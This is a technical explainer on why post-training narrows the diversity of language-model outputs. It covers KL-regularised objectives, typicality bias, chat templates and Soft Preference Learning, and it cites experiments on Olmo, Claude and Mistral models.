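# Training and prompting methods that restore output diversity in aligned language models

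## What is output diversity, and what would it mean to restore it?

Output diversity is how much a language model's replies differ when people ask it the same question many times. It is often very low in today's chat assistants. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 100 times, in separate calls, to name a US state. The model answered California 95 times, and its 100 replies named only two states.

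No single reply in that run is wrong, so someone who asks only once won't notice the pattern. It also appears across models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 questions with one-word answers to 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, mostly eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named. In a study of American undergraduates from around 2004, 31% gave oak as their first answer, though the comparison is loose because the students were listing as many trees as they could. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

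Output diversity matters whenever people want more than one answer from a model, such as in brainstorming, simulated surveys, or repeated attempts at a hard problem. It is also relevant to safety, because the training that narrows a model's answers also teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling program picks one token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over complete answers y, and each reply is one draw from it. Separate calls share no memory, so the model can't balance its answers across them. If the distribution puts about 0.95 of its probability on California, we should expect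 about 95 Californias in 100 draws.

### How training sets the distribution

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The second is preference training, which uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, such as a maths result, and rewards the correct ones.

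Some models skip stages of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, an open model family whose makers publish a checkpoint after each stage. Two of its branches go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, while the RL-Zero branch goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Preference training usually carries a brake. A model that chased reward alone could drift into odd text that happens to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away from an earlier model, the reference model π_ref:

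maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here r is the reward, the average runs over answers drawn from π, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price. This objective has a known exact solution:

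π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Two answers with equal reward keep the odds they had in the reference model. If one answer has a higher reward, its odds over the other are multiplied by exp(reward difference / β). With β at 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.5, two answers that were equally likely end up at odds of about 148 to 1. The KL penalty limits how far the distribution moves, but it doesn't guarantee that several good answers remain likely. Some developers omit the penalty, as Olmo 3's did in the RLVR stage. Researchers still dispute how much of the narrowing comes from the objective and how much from the training data.

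### Entropy, temperature and mode collapse

Entropy, H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y), is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and log N when N answers are equally likely, so its exponential, e^H, can be read as an effective number of answers. If California has probability 0.95 and one other state has the remaining 0.05, H is about 0.20 and the effective number is 1.22, out of a possible 50.

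Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its answers on one or a few options (the "modes" of the distribution) even though many would be acceptable. The term doesn't apply to questions with one correct answer, such as the capital of France, where near-zero entropy is desirable.

The obvious remedy is temperature, a sampling setting T. The program raises each next-token probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it towards uniform, and lower values sharpen it. In the limit T = 0, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

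Raising the temperature is a poor way to restore diversity, partly because the gaps between the scores a model gives to different answers are too wide. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. They then read the scores behind such answers and found the top two options more than 14 nats apart on some targets. A gap of 14 nats (units of natural logarithm) means odds of about 1.2 million to one. Sampling at temperature T divides the gap by T. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85 nats, so reducing a 14-nat gap that far would take a temperature near 17. The interface allows a maximum of 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

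Raising the temperature also makes text less coherent, because it moves probability from the top-ranked tokens to the unlikely ones, including tens of thousands that make no sense in context. Each of these has a tiny probability, but their total grows quickly. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, computed this exactly for a request to name a random US state. As they raised the temperature, a substantial share of the probability went to invalid text well before the states were close to equally likely.

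Filters that keep only the top-ranked tokens help if the valid tokens rank first. They did for US states. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues supplied the exact number of valid tokens at each step, a filter could keep all the states and nothing else. Rank was a less reliable guide for stories. For a story whose first word was "In", they forced different second tokens on the open model Qwen3.5-35B and had a compressed version of the same model grade the results. The token ranked 42,273rd led to a story with full marks, while the one ranked 208th gave "Ineeded to write a story". Any rank cut-off that keeps the first token also keeps the second. The loss of diversity also compounds with length. Under the simplifying assumption that probabilities fall off geometrically with rank, the same team proved that near-perfect validity means losing roughly half the diversity, or more, at every point where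 the text could validly branch.

Raising the temperature can still help a model solve more problems. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), the share of programming problems that a model solved at least once in 100 attempts rose with temperature to a peak of 91% at T = 2.6, then fell. But variety of approach did not recover. The correct programs at that peak had an average structural distance of 0.175 from one another, compared with 0.264 after fine-tuning for variety. Many users of hosted models may also have no working temperature control. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, returned answers just as spread out as before.

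### Measuring variety

Counting distinct replies can measure diversity when the answers are short, such as the names of US states, but not when they are stories, because two long texts almost never match word for word. For longer replies, researchers convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and compare every pair. Semantic diversity is one minus the mean similarity across pairs. It is 0 when all the replies mean the same thing and rises as their meanings differ more.

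Text can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the fully trained reasoning model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Embedding measures can also mislead, because they are sensitive to style. In a pilot, Parikh found that an embedding measure marked Baidu's Ernie 4.5 as the panel's clearest outlier because of its wordiness and formatting. On one-word answers, the same model was in the more conventional half of the panel.

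When the valid answers form a known list, coverage has a simpler definition, the share of the list that appears in a fixed number of samples. Claude 4 Sonnet named two of the 50 states, which gives a coverage of 0.04. Even 100 uniformly random draws would reach only about 43 states on average, or 0.87, so a model should not be expected to score 1.

Unlike coverage, total variation distance accounts for how often each answer appears. For two distributions p and q, it is ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. GPT-4o's 100/0 split against a target of 70/30 gives ½ (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30.

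For problems with checkable answers the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers estimate it by drawing n samples, with n at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the share of k-sized subsets that contain no correct answer. With n = 8 samples, c = 2 of them correct, and k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four samples. C(6, 4) = 15 of these miss both correct answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.786. The more obvious calculation treats 2/8 as the true success rate and gives 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.684. That method underestimates pass@k on average, which is why the subset formula is standard.

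Unlike plain accuracy, pass@k is sensitive to variety. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both are 50% accurate, but with four attempts per problem, the first model's pass@4 is 94% and the second's is still 50%. Pass@k can also rise because a model has become more accurate, so it is at best indirect evidence about diversity.

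### Three aims behind the word "restore"

Researchers who set out to restore diversity do not all have the same target in mind.

Many researchers want more variety among good answers. For the US-state question, any spread over the fifty states is acceptable, and a wider spread is better, as long as the model avoids wrong answers such as Toronto. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure this with two numbers. Validity is the total probability on acceptable answers, and diversity is the effective number of acceptable answers divided by the total number of acceptable answers. Counting only good answers matters because some of the base model's variety came from errors. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 38% of the diversity loss remained on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, so most of the variety lost there was among wrong programs. On IFEval, which tests whether a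 model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained.

A more literal aim is to recover the base model's own distribution from before post-training. People write far more about California than about Wyoming, so a model that named all fifty states equally often would not meet this aim. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet list states with probabilities, and found the result close to the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, an open collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12). This is only suggestive, because RedPajama is a stand-in for Anthropic's own data. Even a full return to the base distribution would leave some answers favoured. Parikh compared the panel's leading answers (about six per category) and found that base models already ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance.

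Other users specify the distribution they need, such as a fair die, a 70/30 split, or the known proportions of a population. Base models only partly meet this need. Across three model families, Jang and colleagues measured an average total variation distance from the specified target of about 0.20 for base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions, but every base model still failed on both non-uniform five-option targets. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as the requested distribution grows more complex, and concludes that applications that need statistical guarantees should use external tools.

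When output diversity has a stated target, too much variety is as much an error as too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses a set of human answers as the target and compares the similarity of two independent model answers with that of two human answers. On programming problems, four small models started between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human level. A method that only adds variety would have helped models at one end of that range and harmed those at the other.

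A method can therefore achieve one of these aims and miss the rest. A prompt that produced all fifty states equally often would give as much variety as the question allows, but it would not match the distribution the base model learned, and it would fail a user who wanted states in proportion to their population. A model's text can also match the overall variety of its training data while differing from that data in other ways. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 raised the entropy of an OLMo model's text to that of its training data, but more of that text fell outside the range of the real continuations, and a separate language model assigned it a lower probability than the originals.

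## Where in training is diversity lost, and why?

The most direct way to find where diversity is lost is to sample the same model after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues did this with 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using 15 tasks that included news summaries, maths, programming, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any reasoning text so that they compared only the final answers.

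The two branches that go through all three stages, Think and Instruct, use different data. Think begins with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, all written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT data leaves out the reasoning traces and draws on more sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero branch, which has only the reinforcement learning stage, consists of six models. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

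| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. The 38% is therefore the loss that remained after a second round of fine-tuning recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so it doesn't show that broader SFT data causes a little over half the loss. The comparison is still good evidence that the data matter, because the same training method lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another.

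The two branches nevertheless end with almost the same diversity. DPO reduced diversity only slightly in Think, which had little left, and much more in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level.

RL-Zero's 93% needs a caveat, since most of these models had not changed much. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with about 97% for Think's and Instruct's. But longer training on code raised one RL-Zero model's single-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its answers there stayed as varied as the base model's (0.44 against 0.41). So reinforcement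 learning can improve a model a great deal without making its answers more alike, at least by this measure.

Jang and colleagues found a more gradual loss in OLMo 2, the previous generation of the same family. They asked each checkpoint to sample from five stated distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split, and measured the total variation distance between its answers and the target. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the total rise. This split is closer to the Instruct pattern than to the Think pattern, although distance from a target is a different measure from semantic diversity.

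Jang and colleagues also tested whether any additional training would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model after trillions more tokens of ordinary pretraining, was slightly closer to the targets than the original (a distance of 0.168 versus 0.203). The instruction-tuned version of the same base scored 0.540. They then added varying fractions of the weight difference between a base model and its tuned successor to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference. Preference training is not necessary for the loss, since the distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after tuning for Mistral-7B, whose developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF.

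### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones, to separate the removal of wrong answers from the loss of good alternatives. If training had only removed errors, diversity would fall across all outputs but stay level among the correct ones. The part of the fall that also appears among correct outputs is a loss of good alternatives.

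They report that real narrowing accounts for 57% to 64% of the diversity loss on maths and under 10% on HumanEval, compared with the 83% on IFEval and 38% on MBPP mentioned earlier. The averages in their appendix imply higher shares for the final Think model. On IFEval, diversity fell by 0.153 over all outputs and by 0.146 over correct ones, a share of about 95%. On MBPP it fell by 0.202 and 0.132, which raises the share from 38% to about 65%, so only the ordering of the tasks seems secure. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable, because the method needs at least two correct answers to a prompt and the base model wrote few correct HumanEval programs.

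A common way to improve accuracy is majority voting, which samples many answers and takes the most frequent one. It helps less when a model loses diversity among its correct answers, because the samples are then near copies. Two of the Olmo models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on a single attempt. With majority voting over 16 samples, the one with twice as much diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points, and the other gained 7.

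### Imitating a narrow source

The largest single drop in these studies came during SFT, which uses no reward or human preferences. SFT raises the probability of the example answers, so a model fits best when its answers have the same distribution as the examples. If two models wrote all the examples, and both tend to answer a given question in much the same way, a model that fits the examples perfectly will do the same. Karouzos and colleagues give this explanation for Think's 62% loss. By the end of training, Think had lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, where examples from two models are least likely to cover the range of reasonable answers.

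Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of diversity, by making the Think models answer immediately. Accuracy on hard maths and programming dropped by about 30 points, and they report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their per-task figures support this on most other tasks, but diversity rose on all three summarisation tasks, doubling from 0.16 to 0.32 on one of them, while the judged quality of the summaries fell sharply.

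### Typicality bias

Preference training adds a cause of its own. The team behind *Verbalized Sampling* argues that human raters favour text that feels familiar, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. They call this typicality bias, and they link it to psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and tend to trust what is easy to read. Their model of the reward is:

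r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. The log-probability under the base model stands in for familiarity, since a base model gives high probability to the kind of text it has seen often. (The full version has a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.)

The consequence follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

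π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r_true/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref)

The last factor is π_ref raised to the power α/β, so the two powers of π_ref combine:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Whenever α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and training amplifies the base model's differences in probability. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, or odds of 2 to 1. With unbiased raters, the odds stay at 2 to 1 after training, so when the model tells one of these jokes, it tells the first one two-thirds of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the odds become 2^6.7, or about 104 to 1, so the second joke appears only about 1% of the time.

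Among equally good answers, this is the same as sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of 1/γ, here about 0.15. The bias breaks ties, so it should matter most for requests with many equally good answers, such as jokes and stories. The trained model's most likely answer should also be the base model's most likely answer. Parikh's census fits this fairly well, since base models already ranked the panel's most common answer first in more than half of the categories.

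To test for the bias, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability also tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

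This is strong evidence that α is positive in that dataset, but weaker evidence about how much sharpening happens in practice. The 0.57 estimate is based on log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into γ, as in the joke example, is only an illustration. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or organisation. If the more probable answer tends to be clearer, part of the estimated bias is a reasonable preference for better writing.

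### What the KL-penalised objective selects

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the objective. They ask what a model would look like if training succeeded completely, with unlimited computing power and good data. Their main tool is the log-odds of two answers at the optimum:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

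Two correct solutions earn the same reward under RLVR, so training preserves their relative odds under the reference model. Suppose the reference model uses one correct method 15% of the time, another 1% of the time, and is wrong the other 84%. Perfect training removes the errors and leaves the two methods at about 94% and 6%. Changing the KL coefficient β doesn't change that split, because the objective gives the rarer method no extra reward, even if users want to see it.

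GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

In the remaining case, the rarer answer earns the higher reward, and which answer dominates depends on β. In one of their simulations, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely only when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The familiar answer dominates above that value, and the rarer one dominates below it. A developer who wanted both answers would have to set β almost exactly to this value, and another pair of answers would need a different one.

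They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured before this training. When they adjusted the rewards so that the optimum gave both numbers equal probability, many runs produced the two about equally often. This supports the diagnosis, because only the target had changed.

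The theory doesn't explain why some runs settled on 2, though, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the starting odds. Chance probably played a part. A model that happens to sample one answer more often gets more reward for it, and then samples it even more often. The adjustment did less for open-ended chat. It raised the number of distinct kinds of answer, but semantic diversity stayed between 0.186 and 0.193, about the same as with ordinary training and below the starting model's 0.220.

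*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* has a title that is too strong as a general statement. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so a trained model can fail that standard simply because the reference model already favored some of those answers over others. The abstract of the 2026 conference version is more careful and describes a tendency under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty or equal rewards.

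In this argument, the loss of diversity comes from maximising reward rather than from the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already argued that maximising reward without a penalty unavoidably collapses the distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to the reward-maximising part of the objective, which the penalty opposes. The formula is consistent with both papers, since a very large β gives back the reference model with all its variety, and the distribution narrows as β shrinks.

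*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof uses the same exact solution to show that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The two papers agree on the mathematics but mean different things by "collapse". An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets the condition in this proof, but no user will ever see it.

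Researchers disagree more substantively about the direction of the penalty. The standard term, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL. Many researchers expect it to concentrate probability on a single peak, and expect forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), to cover all the peaks. Karouzos and colleagues use this idea to explain why DPO narrowed the Instruct model's outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the intuition comes from fitting very simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to complicated ones. A language model is flexible enough to represent many peaks, so either direction can produce varied or collapsed outputs, depending on β, the rewards and the reference model.

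### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The 1/β term also exaggerates the majority preference when raters disagree. Standard reward models assume that the log-odds of a rater preferring A to B equal the difference in their rewards. If 60% of raters prefer A, the fitted difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the two answers start out equally likely, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1 the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters, but with β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, and it gives A more than 98% of the time.

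This can happen with no typicality bias and no mistake in the reward model. The raters did prefer A by 60 to 40, and the objective treated that split as a small but consistent difference in quality. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, Xiao and colleagues identified this amplification in 2024 and proposed a penalty designed to make the model's outputs match the raters' split, and Chakraborty and colleagues argued the same year that a single reward model cannot represent people who disagree. The effect is most worrying for questions of value, because the 40% who preferred the other answer are not making an error.

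### Chat templates

Some of the narrowing depends on how the prompt is formatted. Chat software wraps each message in a template, a fixed set of special markers and role labels that mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the full template and as bare text. Bare text produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, it doubled Llama-3-8B's semantic diversity from 0.19 to 0.38. Requests for random news items produced mostly science stories with the template, while bare text also produced stories about sport, health and politics.

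The chat template's exact markers matter less than its conversational format. Replacing the markers with meaningless strings in the same layout increased diversity only modestly. Plain "user" and "assistant" labels increased it somewhat more, but answers were still less varied than with bare text. Raising the temperature also had a weaker effect when the template was present.

Prompting with bare text can also lower benchmark scores. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the usual template, then tested it with and without the template. Removing the template lowered its score from 39% to 24% on GSM8K and from 31% to 16% on IFEval, slightly below the untuned base model's 26% and 18%. This seems to have undone much of the effect of fine-tuning, so the variety came back along with the base model's weaknesses.

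A version fine-tuned without any template partly avoided that trade-off. It scored 44% and 31%, and its diversity on a story-writing task was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the templated version and 0.55 for that version when given bare text. On two sets of shorter stories, however, it was only slightly more varied than the templated version. The template therefore seems to trigger narrowing that the model has already learned, rather than cause it independently.

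These results also count against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that diversity loss cannot be addressed at inference time alone. Their evidence was that switching off the reasoning step rarely helped. Yun and colleagues changed a different part of the prompt and recovered a good deal of variety from the same weights, though quality fell.

### How the explanations combine

The accounts of preference training are easier to compare in a single equation. Putting the typicality reward into GX-Chen and colleagues' formula gives:

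log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = (1 + α/β) · log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r_true(y₁) − r_true(y₂)]/β

Typicality bias enlarges the first term, which is the advantage an answer already had in the reference model. The second term reflects differences in quality, as well as majority preferences that the reward model scores as quality. A small β magnifies both. When the familiar answer is also the majority's favourite, the two effects add in log-odds, so they multiply in odds.

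SFT affects the same equation. The *Verbalized Sampling* derivation uses one model both to measure familiarity and as the reference for the KL penalty, and in practice the reference is usually the model after SFT. If SFT has already raised the odds of one answer over another from 2:1 to 20:1, preference training starts from 20:1, and typicality bias pushes the odds further toward whichever answer the base model favored.

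The explanations differ on which fix would be enough. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, biased preference data can cause collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective can cause it even with high-quality data. Both claims follow from the equation. With unbiased raters, α would be zero, but a small β would still magnify every small difference in reward. Biased raters would still sharpen the first term even if true rewards were exactly equal, which would remove the second.

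RLVR is a useful test because a program assigns the reward without favoring familiar text, so α should be zero. If typicality bias were the main cause, RLVR should do little harm to the variety of correct answers. RL-Zero's 93% fits that prediction, but it fits the equal-reward case in GX-Chen and colleagues' theory equally well. Olmo 3's developers used no KL penalty in that stage, which in theory leads to total collapse, but training stopped long before then, so the theoretical optimum can be a poor guide to a real training run. In the Instruct branch, however, the same kind of reinforcement learning removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

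No study has measured how much each cause contributes in a single model. In both Olmo generations, each stage of the full pipeline starts from the model produced by the previous stage, so a small loss of diversity at DPO may only mean that little diversity remained after SFT. Jang and colleagues note this limitation in their results. Separating the causes would require training copies of the same base model with different combinations of SFT data, preference data and objective.

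## Can preference training keep more than one good answer?

Preference training narrows a model's answers partly because its objective magnifies small differences in reward, and partly because of the pairs of answers it learns from. Some researchers change the objective by giving diversity its own weight. Others keep the objective and choose different pairs, so that good but unusual answers are preferred more often. Most of this work builds on DPO, which is simpler to modify than RLHF.

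### How DPO learns from a pair

Each training example is a prompt with two answers, a winner y_w and a loser y_l. In the standard reward model, a rater prefers y_w with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). DPO rearranges the exact solution, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c(x)

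The constant c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Training then minimises this loss:

−log σ(β · log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

Before training, the model equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and σ(0) = 0.5, which means an even split among raters. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the odds quadruple, but with β = 0.1 the implied split only moves to 53.5%. To match raters who split 80 to 20, the odds have to change by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the two answers started out equally likely, the trained model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

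Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use this 80/20 case in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* to argue that the objective itself needs changing. They point out that many such splits don't reflect a real difference in quality. For example, if raters have no strong preference between two synonyms, a good model would keep using both.

### A separate weight for entropy

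The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model often gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward therefore favours varied answers but discourages those that are improbable under the reference model.

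Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. This seems to contradict the view that reward maximisation narrows the distribution and the penalty resists it. But their complaint is really that a single number, β, controls both parts, so a developer can't ask for more entropy without also tying the model more closely to the reference. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives entropy a weight λ of its own:

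maximise E[r(x, y)] + λ · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

To find the optimum, write every term as a sum over answers. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same constant for every answer:

r(y) + β · log π_ref(y) − λ · log π(y) − λ = constant

Solving for log π(y) and taking exponentials gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/λ) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

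Setting λ = β gives the usual solution. The pairwise loss compares λ · log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] with β · log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)], and it is ordinary DPO when λ = β.

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the raters' 80/20 split now produces odds of 4^(1/λ) to 1. At λ = 0.2 the odds are 1,024 to 1, so doubling the weight still leaves the minority answer with a probability of about 0.1%. At λ = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, which matches the raters' split.

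Raising β to 1 in ordinary DPO would also give 4 to 1 in this case, but not when the reference model favors one answer. Suppose the reference model gives the minority's answer ten times as often as the majority's. With β = λ = 1, the trained model gives the majority's answer only 29% of the time, because the reference model's bias applies in full. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, it gives that answer 76% of the time, close to the 80% of raters who prefer it.

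By the same formula, SPL could offset typicality bias. With a bias of strength α, the reference model's log-odds are multiplied by (α + β)/λ, so setting λ = α + β would leave equally good answers at their original odds. Slocum and colleagues did not test this. One drawback is that a larger λ shrinks the effect of every difference in reward, including those that make harmful answers rare.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reverses the trade-off by maximising entropy subject to a constraint on quality.

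### Why this differs from a higher temperature

The SPL optimum equals the DPO optimum raised to the power β/λ and rescaled, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of λ/β to whole answers. Slocum and colleagues call this a global temperature. The usual temperature setting applies to one token at a time and can give quite different results.

Suppose a model has three possible answers. It starts with token A 40% of the time, and A has only one continuation. It starts with B 60% of the time and then splits 70/30 between two continuations. The three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18, so the first B answer is the most likely. An ordinary temperature of 2 flattens the choice at each token. The A answer rises to 0.45 and the first B answer falls to 0.33, because the B answer depends on two flattened choices and the A answer on only one. A global temperature of 2 gives 0.37,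 0.38 and 0.25, which makes the probabilities more even but keeps the answers in the same order.

Preserving the order doesn't guarantee readable text, because flattening could still give incoherent strings a large total probability. For answers of a fixed length, the two kinds of temperature would even be identical if each token's probabilities didn't depend on the tokens before it. Training probably also helps keep SPL models coherent, because they learn from pairs of mostly fluent answers, whereas raising the sampling temperature makes every unlikely token more likely at every step.

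### What SPL achieved

For the chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They held β at 0.1, varied the global temperature from 1 to 11, and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity to produce nine trade-off curves. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine. When they also filtered out unlikely tokens while sampling from the DPO model, SPL beat every alternative on six of the nine.

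Quality fell as λ rose, but SPL's output was never mostly nonsense, even at a global temperature of 11. The DPO model's unfiltered text was nearly always nonsensical above an ordinary temperature of 1.5. Moderate values of λ gave the best results, well below the λ = 1 that would match the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise is one reason, since raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF and much of that disagreement may be random error, which amplifying the majority helps to remove.

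The maths results show who benefits. Starting from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, they trained DPO and SPL models on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, and sampled 128 solutions to each problem. Their measure, which they call best-of-N accuracy, is the same as pass@k. These are the results on GSM8K at a global temperature of 1.1:

| Problems | Pass@1, DPO | Pass@1, SPL | Pass@128, DPO | Pass@128, SPL |
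|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

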